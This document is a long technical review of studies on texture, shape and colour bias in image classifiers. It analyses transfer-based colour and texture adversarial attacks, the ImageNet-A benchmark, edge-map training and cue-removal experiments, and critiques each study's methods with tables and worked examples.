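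Jiang and colleagues conclude that existing defences are ineffective against attacks that don't limit pixel changes. This is fair for ACA and APA, which still fooled the debiased network on more than half of the photographs, but too pessimistic for the colour attacks and tAdv. Jiang and colleagues put the ordinary ResNet-50 in a separate table and don't compare it with the debiased one.

### What a transfer rate measures

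All of these are transfer attacks, so their success depends on how alike the surrogate and the target are, as well as on how robust the target is. A little calculus shows how the two mix. For a small change δ to an image x, the target's loss rises by about

∇L_T(x) · δ

where ∇L_T(x) is the gradient of the target's loss. The attacker doesn't know this gradient and uses the surrogate's instead. If δ has length d and points in the direction of the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

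d ‖∇L_T(x)‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length ‖∇L_T(x)‖ measures how sensitive the target is, and cos θ measures how closely the two networks agree about which changes matter.

Suppose network A has a sensitivity of 10 and hardly resembles the surrogate, with cos θ = 0.1, while network B has a sensitivity of 4 and resembles it more, with cos θ = 0.5. With d = 1, the attack raises A's loss by 1 and B's by 2, so B looks easier to fool. An attacker who knew each network's weights would raise A's loss by 10 and B's by 4. Ranking networks by transfer rate can therefore reverse their ranking by robustness. This approximation is not close for the large changes made by colour attacks, but sensitivity and resemblance to the surrogate still affect the loss.

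Such reversals occur in the published results. The appendix of *Natural Color Fool* reports NCF's success against two transformers, ViT-B and PiT-Ti, with two surrogates. Without an attack, the transformers misclassified similar shares of the photographs, 10.7% for ViT-B and 11.6% for PiT-Ti.

| Surrogate | Errors by ViT-B | Errors by PiT-Ti |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 62.7% | 39.9% |
| XCiT-N12 | 38.5% | 55.8% |

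Images fitted to ViT-S probably work so well on ViT-B because ViT-S is a smaller network from the same family. ViT-B would appear to be the weaker network if the images were fitted only to ViT-S, but the stronger one if they were fitted only to XCiT-N12.

Jiang and colleagues' results show a similar reversal between two transformers, Swin-B and PVT-v2, under DiffPGD-MI. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Swin-B misclassified 26.5% of the images and PVT-v2 misclassified 48.5%. With ViT-B as the surrogate, Swin-B misclassified 42.1% and PVT-v2 misclassified 33.8%.

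*TRAIL* (2025), which proposes another attack that uses an image generator, notes that the changes made by existing transfer attacks still depend heavily on the surrogate. An attacker can reduce this dependence by fitting an image to several networks together. In *Natural Color Fool*, the attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 71.6% of photographs when it used three surrogates together, compared with 64.3 to 66.7% when it used each one alone.

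The success of the hue and saturation shift depends much less on the surrogate. With three different surrogates, the attack made the ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify 49.7%, 53.2% and 54.6% of the photographs. With four surrogates, Swin-B's error rate stayed between 16.8% and 21.1%. The attack adjusts only two numbers, so it can't be fitted closely to any one network. Differences between targets are therefore more likely to reflect how they handle colour, so the debiased ResNet-50's lower error rate of 35.1% is good evidence that it resists false colours better than the ordinary one.

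The surrogate can still affect the attack's strength. If the surrogate tolerates odd colours, the search runs longer and alters the image more heavily than if the surrogate misclassifies it on the first try.

### Adversarial training again

Jiang and colleagues had no ordinary ViT-B to compare with the adversarially trained one, because the ordinary ViT-B was the surrogate. But their other tests include the ordinary ViT-B as a target, with MobileNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileViT-S as surrogates:

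| Attack | Ordinary ViT-B, three surrogates | Adversarially trained ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 8.4% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 33.6 to 38.6% | 38.9% |
| NCF | 35.8 to 39.1% | 35.8% |
| ColorFool | 14.2 to 24.3% | 31.2% |
| cAdv | 30.6 to 33.1% | 20.6% |
| tAdv | 15.3 to 16.5% | 11.3% |
| DiffPGD-MI | 28.7 to 30.3% | 19.7% |

Adversarial training gave no protection against the hue and saturation shift, the attack for which the choice of surrogate matters least. It cut the damage from tAdv by more than half, to 3 points above the clean error rate instead of 6 to 8, even though the images came from an ordinary network of nearly the same design and so should have transferred well. In the ResNet-152s of Bhattad and colleagues, adversarial training also helped more against added texture than against recolouring.

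cAdv is the exception. Part of the drop in its success may come from the surrogate, since cAdv images fitted to ViT-B also did worse on the ordinary ResNet-50 (26.1%) than those fitted to MobileNetV2 (39.6%) or MobileViT-S (33.2%).

*Natural Color Fool* tested five adversarially trained convolutional networks on images made to fool Inception-v3. Three are built like ResNets, and two of those, like the network Yang and colleagues attacked with patches, have layers that smooth out noise. The other two are Inception-type networks trained on adversarial images made for other networks. The table again shows the share of correct answers lost, as a range for each group.

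| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained, ResNet-type | Adversarially trained, Inception-type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 31% | 37 to 39% | 10 to 13% |
| NCF | 43% | 45 to 50% | 24 to 27% |
| ColorFool | 19% | 33 to 40% | 7 to 10% |
| cAdv | 14% | 17 to 19% | 11 to 14% |
| ReColorAdv | 9% | 5 to 6% | 5 to 8% |

ReColorAdv changes colours by only a small amount, so adversarial training against small pixel changes could plausibly help against it. The ResNet-type networks did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 under the other four attacks, all of which make larger changes. *Natural Color Fool* suggests that the smoothing layers don't help because colour attacks create little fine-grained noise for them to remove.

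The Inception-type networks were usually fooled less often than the ordinary ResNet-50, but this may be due more to their design than to adversarial training. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary Inception-v3 misclassified 21 to 27% of photographs under the hue and saturation shift, about half the ordinary ResNet-50's rate. *Natural Color Fool* reports no transfer rate for an ordinary Inception-v3, because it used that network as the surrogate.

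Nobody measured the shape bias of these networks, but adversarial training substantially raised shape bias in every network that Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen tested. If adversarial training had the same effect here, the ResNet-type networks are further examples of networks that gained shape bias without becoming more resistant to false colours.

### Greyscale as a defence

The same experiment shows how much of the attacks' success comes from colour itself and how much from the brightness changes that recolouring can cause. *Natural Color Fool* converted the attacked photographs to greyscale before feeding them to a VGG-19. The table compares the share of correct answers lost with and without the conversion.

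| Attack | Colour images | Greyscale images |
|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 39% | 9% |
| NCF | 52% | 15% |
| ColorFool | 23% | 6% |
| cAdv | 14% | 1.5% |

Removing hue and saturation removes most of the effect. The rest must come from changes in brightness and contrast, and it is smallest for cAdv, which is designed to keep the original lightness. A network that preferred texture but ignored colour would have lost about as many correct answers as VGG-19 did in greyscale, so texture bias can explain little of the damage.

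Converting images to greyscale as a defence raised VGG-19's error rate on unaltered photographs from 11.4% to 26.7%, so under cAdv the network was wrong more often in greyscale (27.8%) than in colour (23.4%).

JPEG compression, by contrast, gave no protection against NCF. Compressed NCF images caused VGG-19 to misclassify 55% of the images it had originally classified correctly, slightly more than without compression. Bhattad and colleagues had found that compression removes most of tAdv's success on the attacked network. This difference would be expected if tAdv relies on fine detail and NCF on broad areas of colour.

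### How much shape bias vision transformers have

Vision transformers could provide another test of the texture-bias explanation if they rely more on shape than convolutional networks do. Several studies report that they do, but most compare networks that differ in more than their use of self-attention.

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* compared four vision transformers with a ResNet-50 trained on the same data, first the full ImageNet collection and then the usual 1,000 classes. The transformers had more shape bias, but they were also much larger. Further training on images with colour distortion, noise, blur and other alterations raised the shape bias of both kinds of network, as it had for the ResNet-50s of Hermann and colleagues.

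The study also compared the networks' mistakes with people's. The transformers were more like people in which categories they tended to get wrong, but the ResNet was more like people in what it mistook each category for, such as whether it called a car a truck or a dog. The usual shape-bias ratio doesn't capture most of this, because it leaves out answers that match neither cue.

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) compared ImageNet-trained networks of nearly equal size. DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights, had more shape bias than a ResNet-50 with 23 million. However, DeiT networks usually train with much heavier image augmentation than an ordinary ResNet-50 does. Such augmentation greatly raised the shape bias of Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50s, so a difference in training could easily account for the transformer's greater shape bias.

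*Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (2021) found more shape bias in larger transformers. It also compared a version of DeiT-B that cuts images into 16-pixel squares with one that uses 32-pixel squares. The version with larger squares classified images by shape more often and did better on Stylized-ImageNet, but it was less accurate on ordinary photographs. Larger squares divide a 224-by-224-pixel image into 49 pieces instead of 196, which may give the network less opportunity to pick up fine texture, but the study doesn't isolate the reason.

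*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023), the largest comparison, covers 624 networks trained on ImageNet, including both convolutional networks and transformers. Their shape bias ranged from about 10% to 60%, far below people's 95.9%. The network with the most shape bias, just over 60%, was an EfficientNet, which is convolutional. It was also the most accurate of the 624, and nobody had trained it to prefer shape.

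More accurate networks tended to have more shape bias, with a correlation of 0.45, so accuracy accounts for about a fifth of the variation (0.45² ≈ 0.20). The correlation varied greatly between families of networks, from a strong 0.78 among ResNeXts, a convolutional family, to 0.22 among the standard vision transformers, which was not significant. Transformers are often more accurate than older convolutional networks, so a comparison that ignores accuracy may attribute to self-attention a difference that is associated with better training.

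The study also used a different set of stylized images to estimate how many units near the output represent shape and how many represent texture. Networks with a higher ratio of shape units to texture units had more shape bias in their answers, with a correlation of 0.66. This suggests that the usual cue-conflict score reflects a network's internal features and not only the choice of test images.

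Results from other tests of shape are mixed. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested networks on objects broken into scattered dots or short line segments. Among networks trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet, convolutional networks named 32.5% of the objects correctly on average and transformers 31.2%, not a significant difference. If self-attention by itself made a network much better at joining pieces into an outline, the transformers should have scored higher.

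*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether transformers' internal responses distinguish an object from its background. In several of them, randomly replacing the textures made no difference, so these responses must depend on shape cues such as whether a region is convex or surrounded. This held for transformers trained with labels, without labels and with captions. These networks therefore represent shape, but a classifier may still give that information little weight. Hermann and colleagues found that texture-biased convolutional networks represent shape too.

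Vision transformers often have somewhat more shape bias than an ordinary ResNet-50, but training, size and accuracy seem to matter at least as much as the change from convolution to self-attention. Measuring a network's bias is therefore more reliable than inferring it from the architecture.

### Success rates on transformers and convolutional networks

Jiang and colleagues report results for ordinary convolutional networks and transformers, using surrogates of both kinds. The table gives average error rates for five convolutional networks (MobileNetV2, Inception-v3, DenseNet-161, ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-b7) and three transformers (MobileViT-S, Swin-B and PVT-v2). None of the eight served as a surrogate in these tests.

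| Attack | ResNet-50 surrogate: convolutional | ResNet-50 surrogate: transformers | ViT-B surrogate: convolutional | ViT-B surrogate: transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 41.3% | 28.6% | 38.3% | 28.0% |
| cAdv | 35.6% | 26.5% | 25.4% | 22.7% |
| ColorFool | 21.3% | 11.0% | 26.4% | 15.1% |
| NCF | 49.2% | 31.4% | 37.6% | 26.6% |
| tAdv | 30.2% | 22.1% | 25.7% | 21.9% |
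| DiffPGD-MI | 69.0% | 47.5% | 45.0% | 42.7% |
| ACA | 63.0% | 55.9% | 59.3% | 57.1% |

The transformers made fewer errors than the convolutional networks in every row, even when the surrogate was itself a transformer. Their advantage therefore can't be due only to their differences from a convolutional surrogate, though those differences clearly contribute in the case of DiffPGD-MI. When ViT-B replaced ResNet-50 as the surrogate, that attack's average fell from 69.0% to 45.0% on convolutional networks but by less than 5 points on transformers.

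Results within each group varied widely around the average. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the hue and saturation shift fooled Inception-v3 on 25.9% of photographs and MobileNetV2 on 63.2%, although both are convolutional. Among the transformers, it fooled MobileViT-S on 45.9% and Swin-B on 20.3%. MobileViT-S mixes convolution with self-attention, which might explain some of that gap. But Swin-B and PVT-v2, the two networks the shift fooled least often, also made the fewest errors on unaltered photographs, so their resistance may come more from good training than from self-attention.

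In one experiment, *Natural Color Fool* separated the effect of colour from that of the surrogate by giving photographs random realistic colours without using any network. The table shows the errors this caused.

| Network | Errors, original colours | Errors, random colours | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 16.1% | 34.8% | 22% |
| VGG-19 | 11.4% | 30.9% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.5% | 24.2% | 18% |
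| DenseNet-121 | 7.9% | 20.5% | 14% |
| ViT-S | 13.3% | 32.7% | 22% |
| XCiT-N12 | 13.7% | 25.0% | 13% |
| DeiT-S | 5.8% | 11.6% | 6% |

The last three networks are transformers. ViT-S was about as easily misled by random colours as the most vulnerable convolutional networks, while DeiT-S was the least affected of all. The two have closely related designs, so the difference is most likely due to their training. An obvious candidate is training with distorted colours. Random recolouring is better evidence of dependence on colour than any of the transfer rates, because the colours were not fitted to a particular network, but it can't measure how well a network would withstand a determined attacker.

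*Natural Color Fool* also reports that its images transfer less well between transformers than between convolutional networks. With ViT-S as the surrogate, NCF fooled ResNet-18, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2 on 54 to 58% of photographs, but DeiT-S on only 25.9% and Swin-T, a small version of Swin, on 20.4%. The paper suggests this is because transformers carry information about the class through many layers, while the attack uses only the final output. Differences between the targets may be a simpler explanation. DeiT-S was also the most resistant to random colours, which involve no surrogate, and before the attack both it and Swin-T made far fewer errors than the three convolutional networks.

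### The texture attack on ViT-B

The texture-bias explanation predicts that transformers with more shape bias should gain more against texture attacks than against colour attacks. ViT-B appears to fit this. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its losses compare as follows with those of DenseNet-161, a convolutional network from a different family than the surrogate:

| Attack | Correct answers lost: DenseNet-161 | Correct answers lost: ViT-B |
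|---|---|---|
| tAdv | 24% | 8% |
| DiffPGD-MI | 73% | 23% |
| cAdv | 33% | 24% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 38% | 29% |

ViT-B lost a third as many correct answers as DenseNet-161 under tAdv, but about three-quarters as many under the two colour attacks. This is what one would expect from a network that relies less on texture but no less on colour.

This is weak evidence, though, because ViT-B's advantage under DiffPGD-MI was just as large. DiffPGD-MI starts from small pixel changes and copies no texture from another photograph, although Jiang and colleagues call it a texture attack. ViT-B might simply respond to different fine patterns than a ResNet-50 does, in which case both kinds of change would transfer badly to it.

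tAdv also has a built-in bias towards convolutional targets. Whatever network serves as the surrogate for its classification loss, the version designed by Bhattad and colleagues takes its description of texture from VGG-19, which is convolutional. Even with ViT-B as the surrogate, part of the attack therefore aims at patterns that a convolutional network responds to. A fairer test would describe texture with a transformer's features, or use plainly visible textures that nobody had fitted to either kind of network. It would also measure the shape bias of every target, which Jiang and colleagues did not do.

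### Changing the bias without retraining

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and replies in text. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* found that the wording of the question can shift such a model's shape bias. A shape-bias score measured with one prompt may therefore not apply to another.

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* obtained a similar result from an ordinary classifier by giving a transformer a separate output for shape, called a shape token. This token learned from a shape-biased convolutional network. Through that output, DeiT-S had a shape bias of 47% and an accuracy of 67.7%. The paper reports that a single network can show a strong shape bias through one output and a strong texture bias through another.

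Both methods would allow an unusually well-controlled test of the texture-bias explanation. A researcher could show a vision-language model the same attacked photographs twice, once with a prompt that favours shape and once with a prompt that favours texture. The model's weights and training would be the same both times, so they could not explain a difference in errors. If the shape prompt protected the model against added texture but not against false colours, that would strongly support the explanation.

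Neither Jiang and colleagues nor *Natural Color Fool* included a vision-language model in their comparisons of colour and texture attacks. Jiang and colleagues did extend APA to visual question answering, a task for such models. But APA can alter several properties of an image at once, so a wrong answer could come from changed colours, texture or structure, and wouldn't show which of them the model had relied on.

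## Misleading textures in ordinary photographs

Testing a network on unaltered photographs avoids the difficulty of separating the effect of texture from the effect of searching for an image that fools the network. If a network relies on texture, an unusual texture in an ordinary photograph should sometimes be enough to cause an error. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel looked for such errors in *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) and concluded that texture bias explains why networks fail on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because ResNet-50s misclassified them.

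### Linking textures to classes

For cue-conflict images, the experimenters decide in advance which texture belongs to which category. Hoak and colleagues wanted to discover these links instead. They showed ImageNet-trained networks 362,880 synthetic pictures of 56 kinds of texture, such as striped, grid and waffled, and recorded which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes each network chose. They then gave every pair of texture i and class j a Texture Association Value:

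TAV_ij = P_ij (1 − H_i) Q_ij (1 − K_j)

P_ij is the share of pictures of texture i that the network assigns to class j. Q_ij is the share of class-j answers that come from pictures of texture i. The entropies H_i and K_j measure spread. H_i is 0 if the network gives every picture of texture i the same class, and K_j is 0 if every class-j answer comes from one texture.

Suppose a network calls 800 of 1,000 striped pictures "zebra" and also gives that answer to 200 pictures of other textures. Then P and Q are both 0.8. If each entropy is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the value is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.36. (The printed formula omits this scaling, without which the bracketed terms could be negative.)

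Many of ResNet-50's strongest links between textures and classes make sense. It tends to classify grids as window screens and waffled textures as waffle irons, and it links paisley patterns with aprons. It classified over 25,000 of the texture pictures, about 7%, with more than 96% confidence. This is good evidence that texture alone can produce a confident answer when it fills the whole picture, but in a photograph, everything else in view can also affect the answer.

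### Inferring a photograph's texture

To find the texture in a real photograph, Hoak and colleagues compare the network's output with its typical responses to the 56 textures. If p is the list of probabilities the network gives the 1,000 classes, and T_i is the list of association values for texture i, they choose the texture with the highest

p · T_i / (‖p‖ ‖T_i‖)

This value is largest when the two lists give the same classes the same relative weights. The method does not use the photograph's pixels directly, so an error by the network can change the reported texture.

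Suppose a network has only two classes, "zebra" and "window screen", which it links to stripes and grids. A small pixel attack makes it classify a photograph of a zebra as a window screen with 90% confidence. The similarity is then 0.99 to the grid texture and 0.11 to stripes, so the method reports a grid, even though the zebra still has its stripes and the attack has hardly changed the picture.

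Hoak and colleagues checked the method with ten graduate students, who chose which of four textures best described each of a set of photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The students agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Agreement exceeded 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but was only 13% for "cobwebbed". Some disagreements are understandable. For example, students called coiled snakes "swirly", while the method's label was "flecked", which describes their scales.

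So the method often finds a texture that people can see. But networks classify most validation photographs correctly, and "hairy" is an easy guess when a photograph has been correctly classified as "dog". The important test would be to have people name the textures in photographs that the network misclassifies.

### Accuracy and confidence

Hoak and colleagues define a class's dominant texture as the one the method reports most often for that class. On validation photographs, networks were up to 67 percentage points more accurate when the reported texture was the dominant one for the correct class. They were also up to 40 points more confident when the reported texture was the dominant one for the class they predicted. The accuracy gap was large in all eight networks tested, which included ResNets, DenseNets and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

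These gaps would probably appear even if texture had no influence on the errors. For example, a network might correctly classify 40 of 50 photographs of zebras with identical stripes and get the other 10 wrong because the animals are partly hidden. The method will tend to report stripes for the 40 and other textures for the 10. Accuracy would then be 100% when the method reports the dominant texture and 0% when it doesn't.

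The confidence gap has a similar weakness. A confident prediction puts most of the probability on one class, so the output resembles the texture most closely linked to that class, whereas a less confident prediction spreads the probability over several classes and can resemble a different texture. Hoak and colleagues conclude that accurate, confident classification requires the right texture, but to show that, they would need to identify textures without using the network's predictions.

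### Collecting photographs that fool a ResNet-50

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from photographs on iNaturalist, Flickr and other websites. They chose 200 ImageNet classes distinct enough that confusing one with another would be a serious mistake. They then had two ResNet-50s classify ten crops of each photograph. They removed any photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

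They also limited how often the same confusion could appear, since some, such as the one between Persian cat and lynx, were very common. Finally, they picked clear photographs by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. The networks' filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the selection by hand left 80.

The finished set has 7,500 photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly. A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% correctly, although ordinary networks usually score at least 90% on standard photographs of the same classes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) found that 801 of 962 models scored below 30% on the set.

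After viewing tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues described several kinds of error. Networks seemed to rely too much on texture and colour in some dragonfly photographs. They also associated wood with nails and snow with shovels, and confused tricycles with bicycles. Changing the colours of one photograph corrected a confident answer of "banana". This is more direct evidence than judging the cause by eye, because the researchers changed the suspected cause, but it concerns only colour in a single photograph.

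### What the 90% figure proves

Hoak and colleagues report that over 90% of ImageNet-A photographs have a texture other than the dominant one for their correct class. In up to 60%, that texture is the dominant one for the class the network predicted. In the rest of the 90%, it matches neither class.

The first figure is unremarkable on its own, because picking one of the method's 56 textures at random would give a texture other than the correct class's dominant one about 98% of the time. The 60% match with the predicted class is far above chance, but the method makes such a match likely whatever caused the error. The ResNet-50 in this test got every ImageNet-A photograph wrong, so its outputs always favoured a wrong class.

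ImageNet-A includes only photographs that the filtering ResNet-50s got wrong, so it also can't be used to compare those photographs with ones they got right. Suppose a network got 1,000 of 10,000 unfiltered dragonfly photographs wrong, and people found a misleading texture in 600 of those and in 5,400 of the 9,000 it got right. The share would be 60% in both groups, so the texture would not help to predict errors, but someone who saw only the errors could mistake the 600 for strong evidence. Hoak and colleagues do compare ImageNet-A with the validation set, but they use the same network-based method to identify textures in both.

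The set is also a poor guide to how common each cause of error is, because Hendrycks and colleagues limited repeated confusions and deliberately avoided many pairs of similar classes. Hoak and colleagues were struck by how rarely the correct and predicted classes shared a dominant texture, as two species of shark might, but the choice of classes made such pairs less likely.

Another result fits the texture explanation better. The networks' outputs on texture pictures resembled their outputs on ImageNet-A more than their outputs on validation photographs. When the networks make errors, they therefore seem to favour classes that they also give to pure textures. One example is "honeycomb", which ResNet-50 gave to several photographs with visibly similar patterns. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) explains that the usual ImageNet-A test considers only the set's 200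 classes. "Honeycomb" is not among them, so the test would not allow that answer.

Texture could produce this resemblance, but so could unfamiliarity. A network may tend to choose the same few classes for any strange image, including both synthetic textures and the odd photographs in ImageNet-A. Replacing the suspected texture in each photograph with a plain surface, while leaving the object's outline visible, would help to distinguish these explanations. If texture caused the error, the network should often classify the altered photograph correctly, and it should do so less often when the experimenters alter an equally large area elsewhere instead.

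Results from training on stylized images are some evidence against texture as the main cause. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points. Mixup, which blends pairs of photographs, raised accuracy to 6.6%, and CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another, raised it to 7.3%. Adversarial training, which usually increases shape bias, lowered accuracy to 1.68%. These results don't rule out a role for texture, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not measure shape bias and chose the images in ImageNet-A to be hard for ResNet-50s.

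### Misleading backgrounds

Backgrounds explain a substantial part of the difficulty. For *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) had volunteers crop nearly every ImageNet-A photograph to a rectangle around the object. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 25.2%. Cropping also enlarges the object once the picture is resized, so the researchers repeated the test with objects kept close to their original size. Accuracy was still 16.9%.

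Any change is likely to raise accuracy somewhat, because the photographs were chosen for having been misclassified. But training a new ResNet-50 had raised it only to about 2%, so this selection effect probably explains little of the improvement from cropping. Cropping leaves the object's own surface intact, so that surface alone can't have caused the errors that cropping corrected.

Background texture may mislead a network. In one photograph, a network classified a garter snake on stone as a stone wall. Hoak and colleagues acknowledge that their method may respond to background textures. This problem differs from classifying a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant, because there the misleading texture is inside the object's outline. A network that relies on background texture may fail to locate the object at all, and a stronger preference for shape may not help if the background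 also contains strong shapes.

Many errors remain after cropping. Li, Li and colleagues selected 3,286 cropped photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong and in which objects were about as large as in ImageNet. Two trained people classified 79.5% and 76.7% of a sample correctly, compared with 49.6% for the best network on the full set. The gap could come from texture, but also from unusual poses, lighting or hidden parts.

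### Training with edge maps

A training method can test the explanation more directly if it makes a network more sensitive to shape and leaves everything else alone. Tripathi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Edges to Shapes to Concepts*, attempted something close to this with a method called ELEAS. It takes the edge map s of one photograph and a second photograph t, cut into patches and shuffled, and blends them:

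x = λt + (1 − λ)s

The blended image gets the edge map's label. The weight λ is random and averages 0.8, so the network has to find an object's faint edges beneath much stronger texture and misleading edges. Each training batch is half these images and half ordinary photographs.

In the table, the result before each arrow is for the ordinary network and the result after it is for the ELEAS version. ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L are small, medium and large vision transformers.

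| Network | Shape bias | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.8% → 23.5% | 2.0% → 5.4% | 76.4% → 77.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 22.4% → 26.0% | 5.6% → 13.4% | 78.0% → 78.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% → 27.9% | 5.9% → 15.4% | 78.6% → 79.0% |
| ViT-S | 33.3% → 34.6% | 16.6% → 28.3% | 74.6% → 80.6% |
| ViT-B | 33.1% → 37.9% | 34.6% → 62.9% | 79.5% → 85.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.0% → 48.1% | 63.4% → 67.4% | 85.8% → 86.2% |

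The paper's headline gain of "up to 28%" is in percentage points. It comes from ViT-B, whose accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 34.6% to 62.9%, a relative increase of 82%. The ResNet-50 gained only 3.4 points, though debiased training added just 1.3 points in the same comparison.

ELEAS made ViT-B better at using shape. The network recognised 41% of a set of edge drawings, up from 14%, and its shape bias rose by nearly 5 points. Tripathi and colleagues attribute the gains in robustness mainly to better encoding of shape. They also found that networks with more internal features devoted to shape tended to do better on ImageNet-A.

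Greater accuracy in general explains ViT-B's result at least as well. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose by 6 points. The ELEAS ViT-B and the ordinary ViT-L have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (85.5% and 85.8%) and on ImageNet-A (62.9% and 63.4%), although the ViT-L has 9 points more shape bias. Across networks, gains on ImageNet-A also don't closely follow increases in shape bias. ViT-S gained more on ImageNet-A than ResNet-152 did, although its shape bias rose by only 1.3 points and ResNet-152's rose by 6.1.

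The training also changed several things besides shape. The transformers were already trained on ImageNet before their 20,000 steps with ELEAS, and the paper reports no control with the same extra training on ordinary photographs alone. Blending may help by itself, since the Mixup-trained ResNet-50 of Hendrycks and colleagues scored 6.6% on ImageNet-A without edge maps, slightly above the ELEAS version's 5.4%. Shuffled patches may also teach a network to ignore clutter, which would help with photographs that have misleading backgrounds.

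The supplement to *Edges to Shapes to Concepts* (2023) reports that adding both CutMix and Mixup to ELEAS raised ViT-S's accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 28.3% to 29.3%, perhaps because the three methods teach partly the same thing. A cleaner test would train two copies of a network on identical blended images, labelled by the edge map for one copy and by the shuffled photograph for the other. If the copy trained on edge-map labels did much better on ImageNet-A, blending and extra training could not explain the difference.

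## Removing texture, shape or colour instead of setting them in conflict

Cue-conflict images show which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree. They reveal little about how much the network needs either cue in ordinary photographs, where the two agree. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues measured that need by removing one kind of information at a time and recording how much accuracy was left. They concluded that standard networks depend mainly on local shape, the contours of small parts, and argued that the cue-conflict experiment was flawed.

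### Three objections to the cue-conflict images

The texture in these images carries colour and local shape with it, so a network that gives the "texture" answer may be responding to one of those instead. Kim and colleagues found some support for this when they compared networks' accuracy on cue-conflict images, class by class, with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the texture cue was partly correlated with accuracy on these shape-only images, which suggests that the textures contained some shape. Accuracy on the shape cue was correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the shape cue seems to consist mostly of local contours.

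Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background. If an aeroplane fills a quarter of a picture and clock texture fills all of it, a network that adds up evidence from every position gets texture evidence from four times as many places. Burgert and colleagues argue that this pushes networks towards texture answers. Consistent with this, networks showed a weaker texture bias in a control by Geirhos and colleagues that confined the texture to the object's outline. But the animal skins in *3DB* covered only the object, and accuracy still fell by at least 90%, so changing an object's surface can greatly reduce accuracy even when the texture doesn't extend into the background.

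The last objection is that people answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure. This could have inflated the human figure of 95.9%, but it can't have affected the networks. The icons probably don't fully explain people's shape answers. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in cue-conflict images, participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%.

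### What the tests remove

Burgert and colleagues used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. They mostly chose the ones that a ResNet-50 classified with the most confidence. They then altered each photograph in four ways:

- To remove global shape, they cut it into a 3-by-3 grid of squares, each about 75 pixels wide, and shuffled them.
- To remove local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide. This destroys the overall arrangement too.
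- To remove texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours but gives little weight to neighbours of a very different colour. Hairs in a coat blend together, while the edge between the coat and a white wall stays fairly sharp.
- To remove colour, they converted it to greyscale.

Twenty people did the same task, and each saw only one version of any photograph. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise. People chose from an alphabetical grid of category names instead of icons, with an extra button for images they could not make out.

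The score is the share of accuracy kept:

accuracy kept = accuracy after removal / accuracy on the original photographs

A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the originals correctly. It kept 79.5% of that accuracy on photographs smoothed to remove texture, so its actual accuracy on them was 76% (0.954 × 0.795). Without local shape it kept 27.6%, which gives an actual accuracy of 26% (0.954 × 0.276). The paper's supplement labels these relative figures as plain accuracy, almost certainly by mistake, because that would mean people recognised 99.9% of the greyscale photographs but only 96.9% of the originals.

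| | Accuracy on originals | Kept without texture | Without colour | Without global shape | Without local shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 97.9% | 99.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 95.4% | 79.5% | 92.4% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 86.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.4% | 91.0% | 96.1% | 93.8% | 60.6% |
| EfficientNet | 85.6% | 89.2% | 98.7% | 87.0% | 24.0% |
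| ViT | 92.9% | 92.1% | 97.7% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| CLIP ViT | 93.6% | 94.9% | 98.4% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the fine shuffle than from smoothing, which is the main evidence for the claim in the paper's title. But it was slightly less accurate without texture than without global shape, so the claim that it relies more on shape than on texture holds only if local shape counts as shape. The network also depends on texture much more than people do. It lost 20.5% of its accuracy when images were smoothed, while people lost 2.1%.

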